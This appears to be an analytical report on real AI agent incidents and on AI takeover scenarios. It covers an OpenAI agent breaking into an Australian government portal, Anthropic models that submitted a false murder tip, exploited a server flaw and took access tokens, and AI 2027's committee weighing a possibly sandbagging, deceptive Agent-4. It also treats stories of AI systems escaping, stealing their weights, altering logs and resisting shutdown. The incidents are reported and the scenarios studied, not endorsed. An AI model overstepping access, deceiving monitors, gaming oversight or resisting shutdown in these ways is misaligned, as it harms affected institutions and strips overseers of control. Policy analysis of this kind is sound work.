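OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked it only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. They found the email on Friday afternoon and began testing its claims on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September, they confirmed the flaw with help from specialists who test systems by trying to break into them. They informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, at 5.26 pm and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The agent's intrusion had ended months before, so taking the portal offline was the only containment step left to the government.

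Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact. It told the minister's advisers two days later, having planned to raise the matter in a regular catch-up. Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting, which took place on 18 September. A briefing document that day again called the incident low impact and said it had no regulatory implications.

The incident mattered to national officials mainly because an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. The rating was reasonable as a measure of damage to the portal, but it did not convey this. Within a week, Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

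Officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September, one of Gallagher's staff saw news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, and asked whether it would announce this one too. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without mutual consent.

Gallagher's team told the prime minister's office the next day, a Saturday, nine days after OpenAI's email. The National Office of Cyber Security and the National Cyber Security Coordinator also learned of the breach that day. A representative of the minister asked McDonald whether he had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier in 2026, explaining that "we will get asked when they were advised". McDonald had not, and said the agency had concentrated on verifying the report, fixing the flaw and searching for further signs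 of intrusion.

Services Australia had therefore handled an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity matter for more than a week. This was enough to close the flaw, but it left officials unsure what the agent had been doing. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, and the technical briefing took place 12 days later, on 22 September. Gallagher said the government had not been confident of its understanding until then. Even after the briefing, Albanese told reporters he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent's interest in medicine spending. OpenAI said its models had been looking up answers to questions about Australia as part of a test.

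### Why OpenAI waited and nobody else noticed

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face intrusion in July. According to ITPro, OpenAI said it spent the time between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a fuller explanation to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more before it spoke to those affected. Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC. Kwon said this was "not good enough" and that the company should have gone directly to ministers.

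The size of the review may explain part of the delay. By the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age. But the size of the review explains the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach better than the 29 days after. A short warning in August that the portal had a serious flaw would have been useful to Services Australia, even if OpenAI did not yet know everything the agent had done.

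At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email. The evidence supports this, as Services Australia noticed nothing in the 83 days before the email. The agent had not interrupted the service or deleted any data, and it had apparently not come back. The portal was old and held nothing very sensitive, so it was probably not a priority for close monitoring. Albanese said that an inquiry would examine why the country's security agencies had missed the intrusion.

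This also counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour, because the company volunteered information that the government might never have found itself. It also means that Australia has little way of knowing how many similar intrusions it has missed, especially by the agents of developers that do not search their records or do not report what they find.

### The government's choices

The government closed the portal, and Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to the government's newer and better-protected site for public data. Albanese set up a taskforce to review the breach urgently and decide whether existing procedures suit incidents involving AI. He also announced a forensic investigation, with help from the Signals Directorate, to find out what else the agents had accessed. The investigation gave the government a way to check OpenAI's account against its own records.

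The taskforce was also to advise on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the case to the Australian Federal Police. Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences", but Marles said the government was still working out whether OpenAI had broken the law. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, but OpenAI says it did not intend this one, and criminal charges often depend on what a person knew or meant to do. The taskforce therefore had to consider whether the law needed to change.

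Australia is considering a duty to report cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the committee they would welcome one. The government also plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. Policy experts told Reuters that the breach might lead the government to toughen its plans. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026) adds that tougher plans could further strain relations with the United States, which Australia's ban on social media for teenagers had already tested.

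Australia had limited power over a company based in another country. Altman declined to attend the October hearing and sent Kwon instead, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The government also wants American AI companies to invest in Australia, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney. Some of the country's cybersecurity agencies want developers to train models in Australia because this would give the government "access and influence" over leading systems. Hosting the companies might give Australia more authority over them, but wanting to attract them also gives it a reason not to punish them too hard.

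OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and described the breach as a new kind of cyber incident. The company promised its own taskforce, with independent Australian experts, to recommend better ways of notifying governments and working with them. It also offered technical help and credits from a cyber defence fund, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports.

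### Anthropic's disclosure in October

Three days after the Sydney hearing, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic was running the models itself, mostly in tests. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the company had briefed the White House on the government cases and notified every agency involved.

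In the best-known case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder. At 11.27 pm on 18 July, the model filled in the page's tip form, writing that it might have information and remembered seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

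Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone. The company said that further analysis might change this view, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police had only an anonymous message that looked as if a person had written it, without the transcript or anything else to indicate that it came from an AI company's test.

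Some of the other cases were closer to accidents. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by mistake. Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the last step of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In other cases the models worked around an obstacle, much as OpenAI's agent had done in Australia. Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and exploited the flaw to run commands and finish its calculation. Mythos 5 took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly for public data that normally costs money.

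Anthropic calls this behaviour persistence, meaning that the model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The company judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, and began fixing training environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new detection and blocking tools stopped all known cases in the company's tests. This is encouraging, but the tools may still miss new cases.

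Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, according to the dates in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. OpenAI took about as long, 83 days, to notify Australia, but it found its incident sooner than Anthropic did and then took much longer to report it.

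The timing is still awkward for Anthropic. At the Sydney hearing on 6 October, its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would tell Australian authorities about any such incident "within a matter of days, or sooner". By then Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week and had not told the police. Orr also said that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised activity on Australian government systems and found none.

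### When to notify

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had learned to inform those affected "even with partial information". The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, took a similar position after Anthropic's disclosure. Its director of public affairs, Joe Gabriel Simonson, wrote that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately, calling this "not optional", according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

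In the Medicare case, early notification would have let Services Australia close the flaw weeks sooner. It would also have helped with the checks that OpenAI was waiting to finish. OpenAI had the agent's records, while Services Australia had the server's logs and knew what was stored there. Neither could establish the full facts alone, but they could have started comparing evidence in August.

There are also good reasons to check first. A developer that searches billions of runs will probably find many that look suspicious but are harmless. Every warning takes time to investigate, and Services Australia needed five days to confirm one fairly precise report. If it received a hundred vague ones, it might miss the one that mattered. A public warning can also alert attackers to an unfixed flaw or spread a mistaken account of what happened.

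Public bodies make the same argument when they have bad news to disclose. In 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded flood victims' personal details to ChatGPT. iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* reports that the authority took more than six months to disclose this and said it had wanted to contact everyone affected "accurately and completely". Services Australia likewise put verification ahead of telling the AI Safety Institute.

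These reasons for waiting apply mainly to announcements to the public or to people whose data may have leaked. They are weaker for a private warning to a system's owner, who can fix the flaw and treat the other details as provisional. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in August and waited to tell the public until the portal was offline. Kwon said the company now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and that it had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

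A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report serious incidents and two days for the most severe, while Fortune (2026) found no equivalent requirement in US legislation. A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have brought OpenAI's email forward by two weeks. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not found. Kwon credited real-time monitoring of training and tests for the faster warning to New South Wales.

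Deadlines also work only if organisations can meet them. Australia's national auditor found that Services Australia had handled only 27% of its own confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025, according to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. The agency's performance had begun to improve by the first quarter of the 2025–26 financial year.

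## AI 2027: a committee decides whether to keep using a system it suspects

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the next few years of AI development as a story. At its turning point, a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against them. The system belongs to OpenBrain, a fictional private company that leads the American AI industry and has a contract with the Department of Defense.

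The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario. In 2021 he wrote a similar forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the earlier forecast a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so this assessment is not independent.

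The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. In the first ending they reached, which seemed most plausible to them, the committee keeps the system running and humanity dies out. They also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, so they wrote a second ending from the same starting point, with their best guess at how people might stay in control.

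### How the authors have revised their dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, meaning roughly AI that matches top human experts at almost any mental task. Their median estimates were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added that November.

Their forecasts then moved later, and in 2026 they moved earlier again. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, was late 2029. Newspapers reported the later dates as a retreat, and AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. By April his median was mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1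 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that real progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

A larger change came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, mostly because of help from AI. In a response quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI 2027 team said that all its forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Co-author Eli Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. If METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, in which an AI that can take over AI research appears in September 2027.

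### What the committee knows

Each copy of the suspected system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, mainly to develop a successor, Agent-5.

The reader learns that Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and distinguished honest answers from merely convincing ones only in a narrow range of subjects. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's written rules. The people at OpenBrain have only indirect evidence of this.

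Some of the evidence against Agent-4 comes from an experiment in which researchers add random noise to copies of it. Noise normally makes a model worse, but these copies do better at some alignment tasks. One explanation is that Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to make itself do those tasks badly. Interpretability probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, also suggest that copies of Agent-4 often think about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that gives them no reason to. The alignment team has also built deliberately hostile models and found that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect the hostility or train it away.

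All of these findings have innocent explanations. Probes raise false alarms, and models sometimes respond to changes in ways nobody understands. The work on deliberately hostile models shows that OpenBrain could have missed a hostile system, but not that it has one. Nobody has caught Agent-4 in an unmistakable act of sabotage.

Even if the committee had been sure that Agent-4 was hostile, it could not have known Agent-4's goals. In the story, Agent-4 comes to value knowledge, influence and its own survival for their own sake, after training in which they were useful for other ends. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had given this kind of outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but was unsure of the figure. Lifland added that any single guess about an AI's exact goal is unlikely to be right.

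The alignment researchers put their evidence in an internal memo. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until the team has done more tests, and to have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but they keep Agent-4 running because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is only two months behind.

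In October 2027, a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress subpoenas officials and executives, and European leaders demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the speed of progress, amends OpenBrain's defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several officials. The administration considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. OpenBrain still owns and runs Agent-4, but the committee now has authority over its use.

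### What each side argues

The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project depends on a system that may be misaligned. They see a serious chance that AI will take over if OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4.

Other researchers and several executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They say a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and they consider both options extreme and unlikely. In an appendix, "AI 2027" adds an argument for this side, that even a hostile Agent-4 could not do much harm because Agent-3 monitors it on secure computers.

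The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise. Agent-4 would get more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continued at almost full speed. This is close to a vote for continuing, because it depends on methods that the alignment team has already found inadequate. If training cannot reliably remove hostility, more training may only hide it.

### What follows from each vote

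In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders conclude that they have dealt with the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful and builds an Agent-5 that serves it.

Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It learns what evidence would make the committee trust it and supplies that evidence. It also builds a fake interpretability tool that gives correct results in every test but wrongly reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Officials come to rely on its advice. AI 2027 puts the last plausible chance for people to keep control in December 2027, a month of booming growth and optimism. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart later agree on a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In Apollo Research's terms, this is a strict loss of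 control, and hardly anyone notices it for more than two years.

In the slowdown ending, public anger and the members' own fears lead to a 6–4 vote the other way, which means two members changed sides if the same ten people vote in both endings. Agent-4 keeps running at first, but OpenBrain locks the shared memory its copies use to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. Weaker models collect the lies in these messages, and the alignment team uses those lies to train a lie detector.

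The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers. They take frozen versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each one the same detailed questions about its research. The versions contradict one another. The researchers work out that Agent-4 had largely learned to read the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this so that it could control the design of its successor. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after this discovery.

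The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can follow. It makes AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but the researchers can see how, and by January 2028 they have used what they learned to build an aligned successor. People survive, and many become rich. The committee ends up controlling the most powerful AI in the world, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives that power back.

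### The choice as a calculation

A simple model separates the committee's disagreement about Agent-4 from its disagreement about China. Suppose there are only two options, stopping and continuing. Let *p* be the chance that the system is hostile, and *L* the loss if it is hostile and keeps running. Stopping costs *C* whether the system is hostile or not. It also adds a chance *q* that a rival's system gets ahead and causes the same loss. The expected losses are:

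continuing: *pL*

stopping: *C* + *qL*

Stopping is better when *C* + *qL* is less than *pL*, or

(*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*

The numbers in this table are invented. In both columns, the rival's system has the same 10% chance of being hostile as the committee's own, so *q* is 10% of the chance that the rival overtakes.

| | Rival unlikely to overtake | Rival likely to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the committee's system is hostile (*p*) | 10% | 10% |
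| Chance that stopping lets the rival overtake | 20% | 90% |
| Chance that stopping leads to the same loss (*q*) | 2% | 9% |
| Loss (*L*) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of stopping (*C*) | 20 | 20 |
| Expected loss from continuing | 100 | 100 |
| Expected loss from stopping | 40 | 110 |
| Better choice | Stop | Continue |

The evidence about the committee's own system is the same in both columns. The decision whether to keep using it changes when the committee believes the chance of being overtaken by the rival is above 80%.

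This makes "the evidence is inconclusive" a weaker argument than it sounds in the story. With the numbers in the first column, a 5% or 10% chance of hostility is enough reason to stop, so the executives can't win the argument without their claim about China.

That claim also has a limit. If the Chinese system is no more likely to be hostile than Agent-4, *q* cannot exceed *p*, because the Chinese system would have to be hostile and also get ahead. When the possible loss is extinction, *L* is so large that even a small gap between *p* and *q* outweighs the ordinary disadvantages of stopping. Raising *L* from 1,000 to 10,000 makes stopping the better choice in the second column too. Assuming equal risk is reasonable in the story, because DeepCent started from stolen weights of the earlier Agent-2 and suspects its own model is also misaligned.

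The executives mostly fear a Chinese system that works as intended and gives Beijing control over the future. That danger is part of *C* in the formula. Someone who thinks it nearly as bad as extinction will set *C* very high and vote to keep using Agent-4 unless the evidence against it is overwhelming. So the two sides could agree on every fact about Agent-4 and still vote differently.

The formula leaves out partial pauses and the value of learning more. The slowdown ending begins with locking the shared memory, which is much less disruptive than a full stop and produces the evidence that settles the matter. A committee could restrict a system for a month and then vote again. Waiting is riskier if the system can use the time to hide its aims. Agent-4 does this in the race ending, so the committee would have had worse information at a second vote than at the first.

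The formula also assumes that stopping works. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, doubts that stopping would be simple. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures introduced by Rob Wiblin, Christiano (2026) argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they would need to stop later. On this view, an early pause is useful partly because it makes a later one possible.

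### Race pressure

In the spring, months before the October vote, OpenBrain's leaders dismiss the safety team's warnings about Agent-3. The general attitude is that the company's methods seem to work and that anyone who disagrees must prove it, which the researchers cannot do. With a Chinese rival close behind, any delay to gather better evidence appears to give China an advantage.

The government has several ways to reduce the Chinese threat, but the committee treats the threat as fixed. In August, the White House drew up a plan to transfer computing power from weaker American companies to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. It does not come up in the October debate. In the slowdown ending, the president carries out a version of it in November.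 DeepCent has caught up by December, but OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent and is ahead again by February.

China, afraid of losing, has already approached American diplomats about arms control, without result. In the race ending, it offers unprecedented concessions in November in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

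The pressure also returns after the committee votes to slow down. In April 2028, some people at OpenBrain want more time before they trust Safer-4, a system far more intelligent than any person. Much of the evidence for its safety comes from other AIs. But DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain goes ahead with Safer-4, which this time happens to be aligned.

American developers may have a longer lead over China than the two months in the scenario. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that the scenario's earlier figure, a Chinese lag of about six months, seemed about right. One index of AI capability put the gap at four months, which they thought was probably too low. They also noted that China did not seem to have merged its AI projects, which it does in the scenario. A longer lead lets a company pause with less risk of being overtaken, but only if the company knows how long its lead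 is and is willing to give some of it up. In a November debate, Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who disagree about how fast AI will advance, agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

### Luck and resistance

The slowdown ending depends on a great deal going right. The copies of Agent-4 have to tell inconsistent lies, and people have to be able to understand the research it hid. Safer-1 must then do difficult work while keeping its reasoning readable, and OpenBrain must solve in a few months a problem it had failed to solve for years. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee is evidence against the assumption that Safer-1's reasoning would stay readable. OpenBrain also uses Agent-4, the system it suspects, to help train Safer-1,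 because it thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

Kokotajlo and colleagues concede much of this. They say that the ending makes optimistic technical assumptions and depends on muddling through with some luck. They consider the vote to slow down better than the vote to race, but they do not endorse many of the choices that follow it. They were trying to predict, and they argue that several leading AI companies are counting on something similar. The team published its recommendations later. Among its publications from the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project lists a longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and proposals for American regulation. In November, the team called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

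This answers the charge that AI 2027 recommends a reckless plan. It also makes the ending poor evidence that a committee would be safe after voting to slow down.

In an online discussion, a reader raised a more damaging objection, that Agent-4 would have fought back. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it could probably have read the discussions about its behaviour. It knows how researchers detect misalignment and could have predicted when they would catch it. The reader suggested that before anyone locked the memory, Agent-4 might have planted a hidden way back into the network, let a competitor steal its weights in a way it could later deny, or leaked damaging information about committee members who favoured caution.

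One author replied that this was probably the best objection the team had received. The author suggested that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research but less good at politics, and that the committee might decide in secret and act before Agent-4 knew. The author added that hacking its way out would have been very risky, and that if Agent-4 could have swayed the committee, the result would have been the "race" ending, which the scenario already describes. None of the reader's suggestions had come up in the team's wargames, though the author admitted that the players may have lacked imagination.

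This reply leaves most of the objection unanswered. As the reader pointed out, locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of network security. The reply shows that the slowdown ending is possible, but the objection is a reason to think it less likely, and the author accepted that it might be. In a 2026 scenario by other writers, Agent-4 does resist.

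The real agents at OpenAI are a reason to take the objection seriously. They read the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, although they were only trying to pass a test. A system trying to avoid being shut down would have a much stronger reason to look for those credentials.

Because the system might resist, a committee would have to secure its own communications and its means of shutting the system down before debating whether to do so, but OpenBrain's committee holds the debate first.

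### Whether the pace is plausible

The scenario moves from unreliable assistants in 2025 to systems beyond human understanding in 2028, which many critics think is far too fast. Marcus calls the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Writing in late 2025, Marcus thought there was a very small chance that events would go exactly as described. Marcus also argued that such stories serve as marketing for AI companies, which raise money by persuading investors that powerful AI is near.

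AI 2027 acknowledges that any detailed forecast will be wrong in some respects. It compares predicting the strategy of a system smarter than people to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It is specific anyway, because a vague claim that the AI would find a way to win would have taught its writers little. Marcus's prediction that general AI would not arrive before the end of President Trump's term in January 2029 looks less safe than it did in 2025. Erdil, the more sceptical participant in the November debate, still gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

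The better criticism now concerns how AI performs on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario projected. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, while real research is messier.

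An earlier criticism on the website Second Thoughts cited Lifland and colleagues' own scoring, in which they estimated that the speed-up AI gave to AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted by that time. A reply, apparently from one of them, pointed out that the revenue of the leading companies had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is relevant because customers pay for work that AI does outside benchmarks, but it is a less direct measure of progress in research. Lifland and colleagues accept that the speed-up is behind schedule. They attribute part of the gap to having overestimated how much AI was already helping when the story began.

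METR's November estimate of the same quantity points the other way. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance that an AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.

A company could face the committee's choice in 2035 instead of 2027, with the same kind of evidence. But the choice is harder when AI progress is fast. If AI does a year of research in a week, a month of testing means giving up a great deal of progress, and a system may be out of date before anyone finishes examining it. If progress were slower, outsiders would have more time to check the evidence and officials would have more time to negotiate.

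### The institutional failures behind the vote

OpenBrain's secrecy leaves few people able to judge the evidence. At the start of 2027, about 200 of the company's researchers and 50 officials know what its best model can do, as do Chinese spies. Only ten of the researchers specialise in alignment. That spring, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will talk to the press. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain takes "deployment" to mean external release. Because it uses Agent-4 only internally, it doesn't tell the institute about the model. The real American testing scheme of 2026 had the same gap for models used only inside a company.

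Given this secrecy, the committee exists only because of a leak. No rule required OpenBrain to show the memo to anyone who could overrule its management. In the slowdown ending, the committee's most useful action is to bring in outside researchers, who increase the number of alignment experts on the project fivefold and help obtain the evidence that the original team could not.

OpenBrain also depends on the system it is investigating. Agent-4 does much of the company's research, guards its network and explains its own discoveries to the people who are supposed to check them. When they ask questions, it gives needlessly confusing answers and says the work is too complicated for them. Agent-3 reads all the code Agent-4 writes, but it is less capable and cannot follow Agent-4's internal reasoning. In August, officials and the company had agreed to have an emergency system for shutting down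 data centres where anyone detected something suspicious. That system plays no part in the October debate, and Agent-4 would have been well placed to interfere with it. A committee in this position would need some evidence that had not passed through the suspect system, and enough people or older models to keep essential work going without it.

The committee's members also have reasons of their own to continue. If the committee stopped, the executives would lose their lead over competitors, and the officials would have to answer for losing America's lead over China. The chief executive, who has the most to lose, drafts the compromise. By joining OpenBrain's management, the government acquired an interest in the project it was supposed to supervise, though it neither bought the company nor took it over. Foreign governments and the public have no vote, though they would share the loss if Agent-4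 proved hostile.

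## Stories in which the system gets away

In *AI 2027*, a private company builds the system that the committee comes to distrust. In several works of popular fiction, the state builds or commissions the machine and then loses control of it. The writers were not trying to forecast, but the officials in these stories face choices that also appear in more serious scenarios.

### Three governments that lose their own systems

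In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a future North American state builds a computer, Colossus, to run its nuclear arsenal. The president gives it irrevocable control of the weapons, expecting an unemotional machine to make the world safer. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and both governments let the machines communicate. When the exchange becomes too fast for people to follow, the leaders cut the link. Each computer then fires a nuclear missile at the other's country, and the leaders restore the link. The scientists try to disable the warheads in secret during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and fires a missile at Los Angeles. In the 1970 film, the two governments hide the first strikes from the public, and the Soviet side blames a meteorite for the loss of a town.

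In the film, officials always know that Colossus is inside the Rocky Mountains, but they cannot attack it because they built it so that no enemy could.

The television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) comes closer to a government losing track of its system. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a billionaire programmer, Harold Finch, builds "the Machine" for the US government to predict terrorism from surveillance data. He also plants hidden code that frees the Machine to protect itself if threatened. When a private intelligence firm threatens it, the Machine arranges its own removal from the nuclear site that houses it, and officials arrive to find it gone. One offers Finch complete autonomy to find it or build another, but he refuses. The Machine keeps sending the government useful warnings from an unknown location. A year later, after a bombing, a senator lets the same firm switch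 on a rival system, Samaritan, which began as a cancelled government project. The firm's director had secretly recruited the leader of the extremist group at the centre of the crisis.

In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023), the Entity is an AI cyber weapon that escaped during a test on a Russian submarine. The US director of national intelligence keeps its origin secret and tries to ally with it. Most governments want to control the Entity, so they compete for a key to the source code inside the wrecked submarine. By the sequel, *The Final Reckoning* (2025), the Entity is taking over the world's nuclear weapons. The American president refuses to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike and lets a team of agents go after the source code, while the CIA director still hopes to capture the system for the United States. The agents trap the Entity on a single drive.

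That ending depends on the Entity having one vulnerable original. A real AI model has no master copy, so destroying one set of its weights leaves any others intact.

### A system that does not accept shutdown

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells *AI 2027* with two main changes. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, and its Agent-4 resists when it expects people to shut it down. The scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo welcomed the change to Agent-4, admitting that in the original slowdown ending it "just rolls over and dies". The main author wrote the scenario during a research programme, with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

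All three companies are private, and in early 2027 the government supervises them but does not run them. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to their security teams. In early summer, a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses medication in a group of hospitals. It removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four intensive-care patients die. The records show that the model had identified the risk of an overdose and did not tell the engineers. Congress then requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing, and spends $1.5 billion on research into understanding and controlling AI.

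Agent-4 appears in September and starts planning its escape. It regards copying itself out of the company as a last resort, because it would have little computing power, no allies and no excuse if someone caught it. Instead, because it helps run OpenBrain's cybersecurity, it lets the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights succeed, and nobody in the United States notices the theft. At DeepCent, the Chinese company, it allies with Deep-1, a misaligned model that already handles DeepCent's security.

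When the safety team's memo about Agent-4 reaches the press on 10 October, the president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best model, Elara-3, to test each other under the Energy Department's supervision. In a week they run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already altered its own logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human experts cannot be sure about either model.

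The president shuts down Agent-4 anyway, because the experts think it more likely than not to be misaligned. This is a much better decision than the committee's in *AI 2027*'s race ending, which was to keep the system running on similar evidence. It fails because OpenBrain can shut down only the copies it has. Before China freezes its copies too, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers around the world.

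In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph. Agent-4 publishes its weights online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up.

Washington responds by threatening to restrict trade with countries that host Agent-4 and to expel their diplomats. It offers countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres access to Elara-3 and 15% of America's AI computing power to share between them. The closest allies also get votes on some of the most important decisions about American AI. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4, at first for minor tasks. Within weeks, several have put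 it in charge of targeting for drones and missiles.

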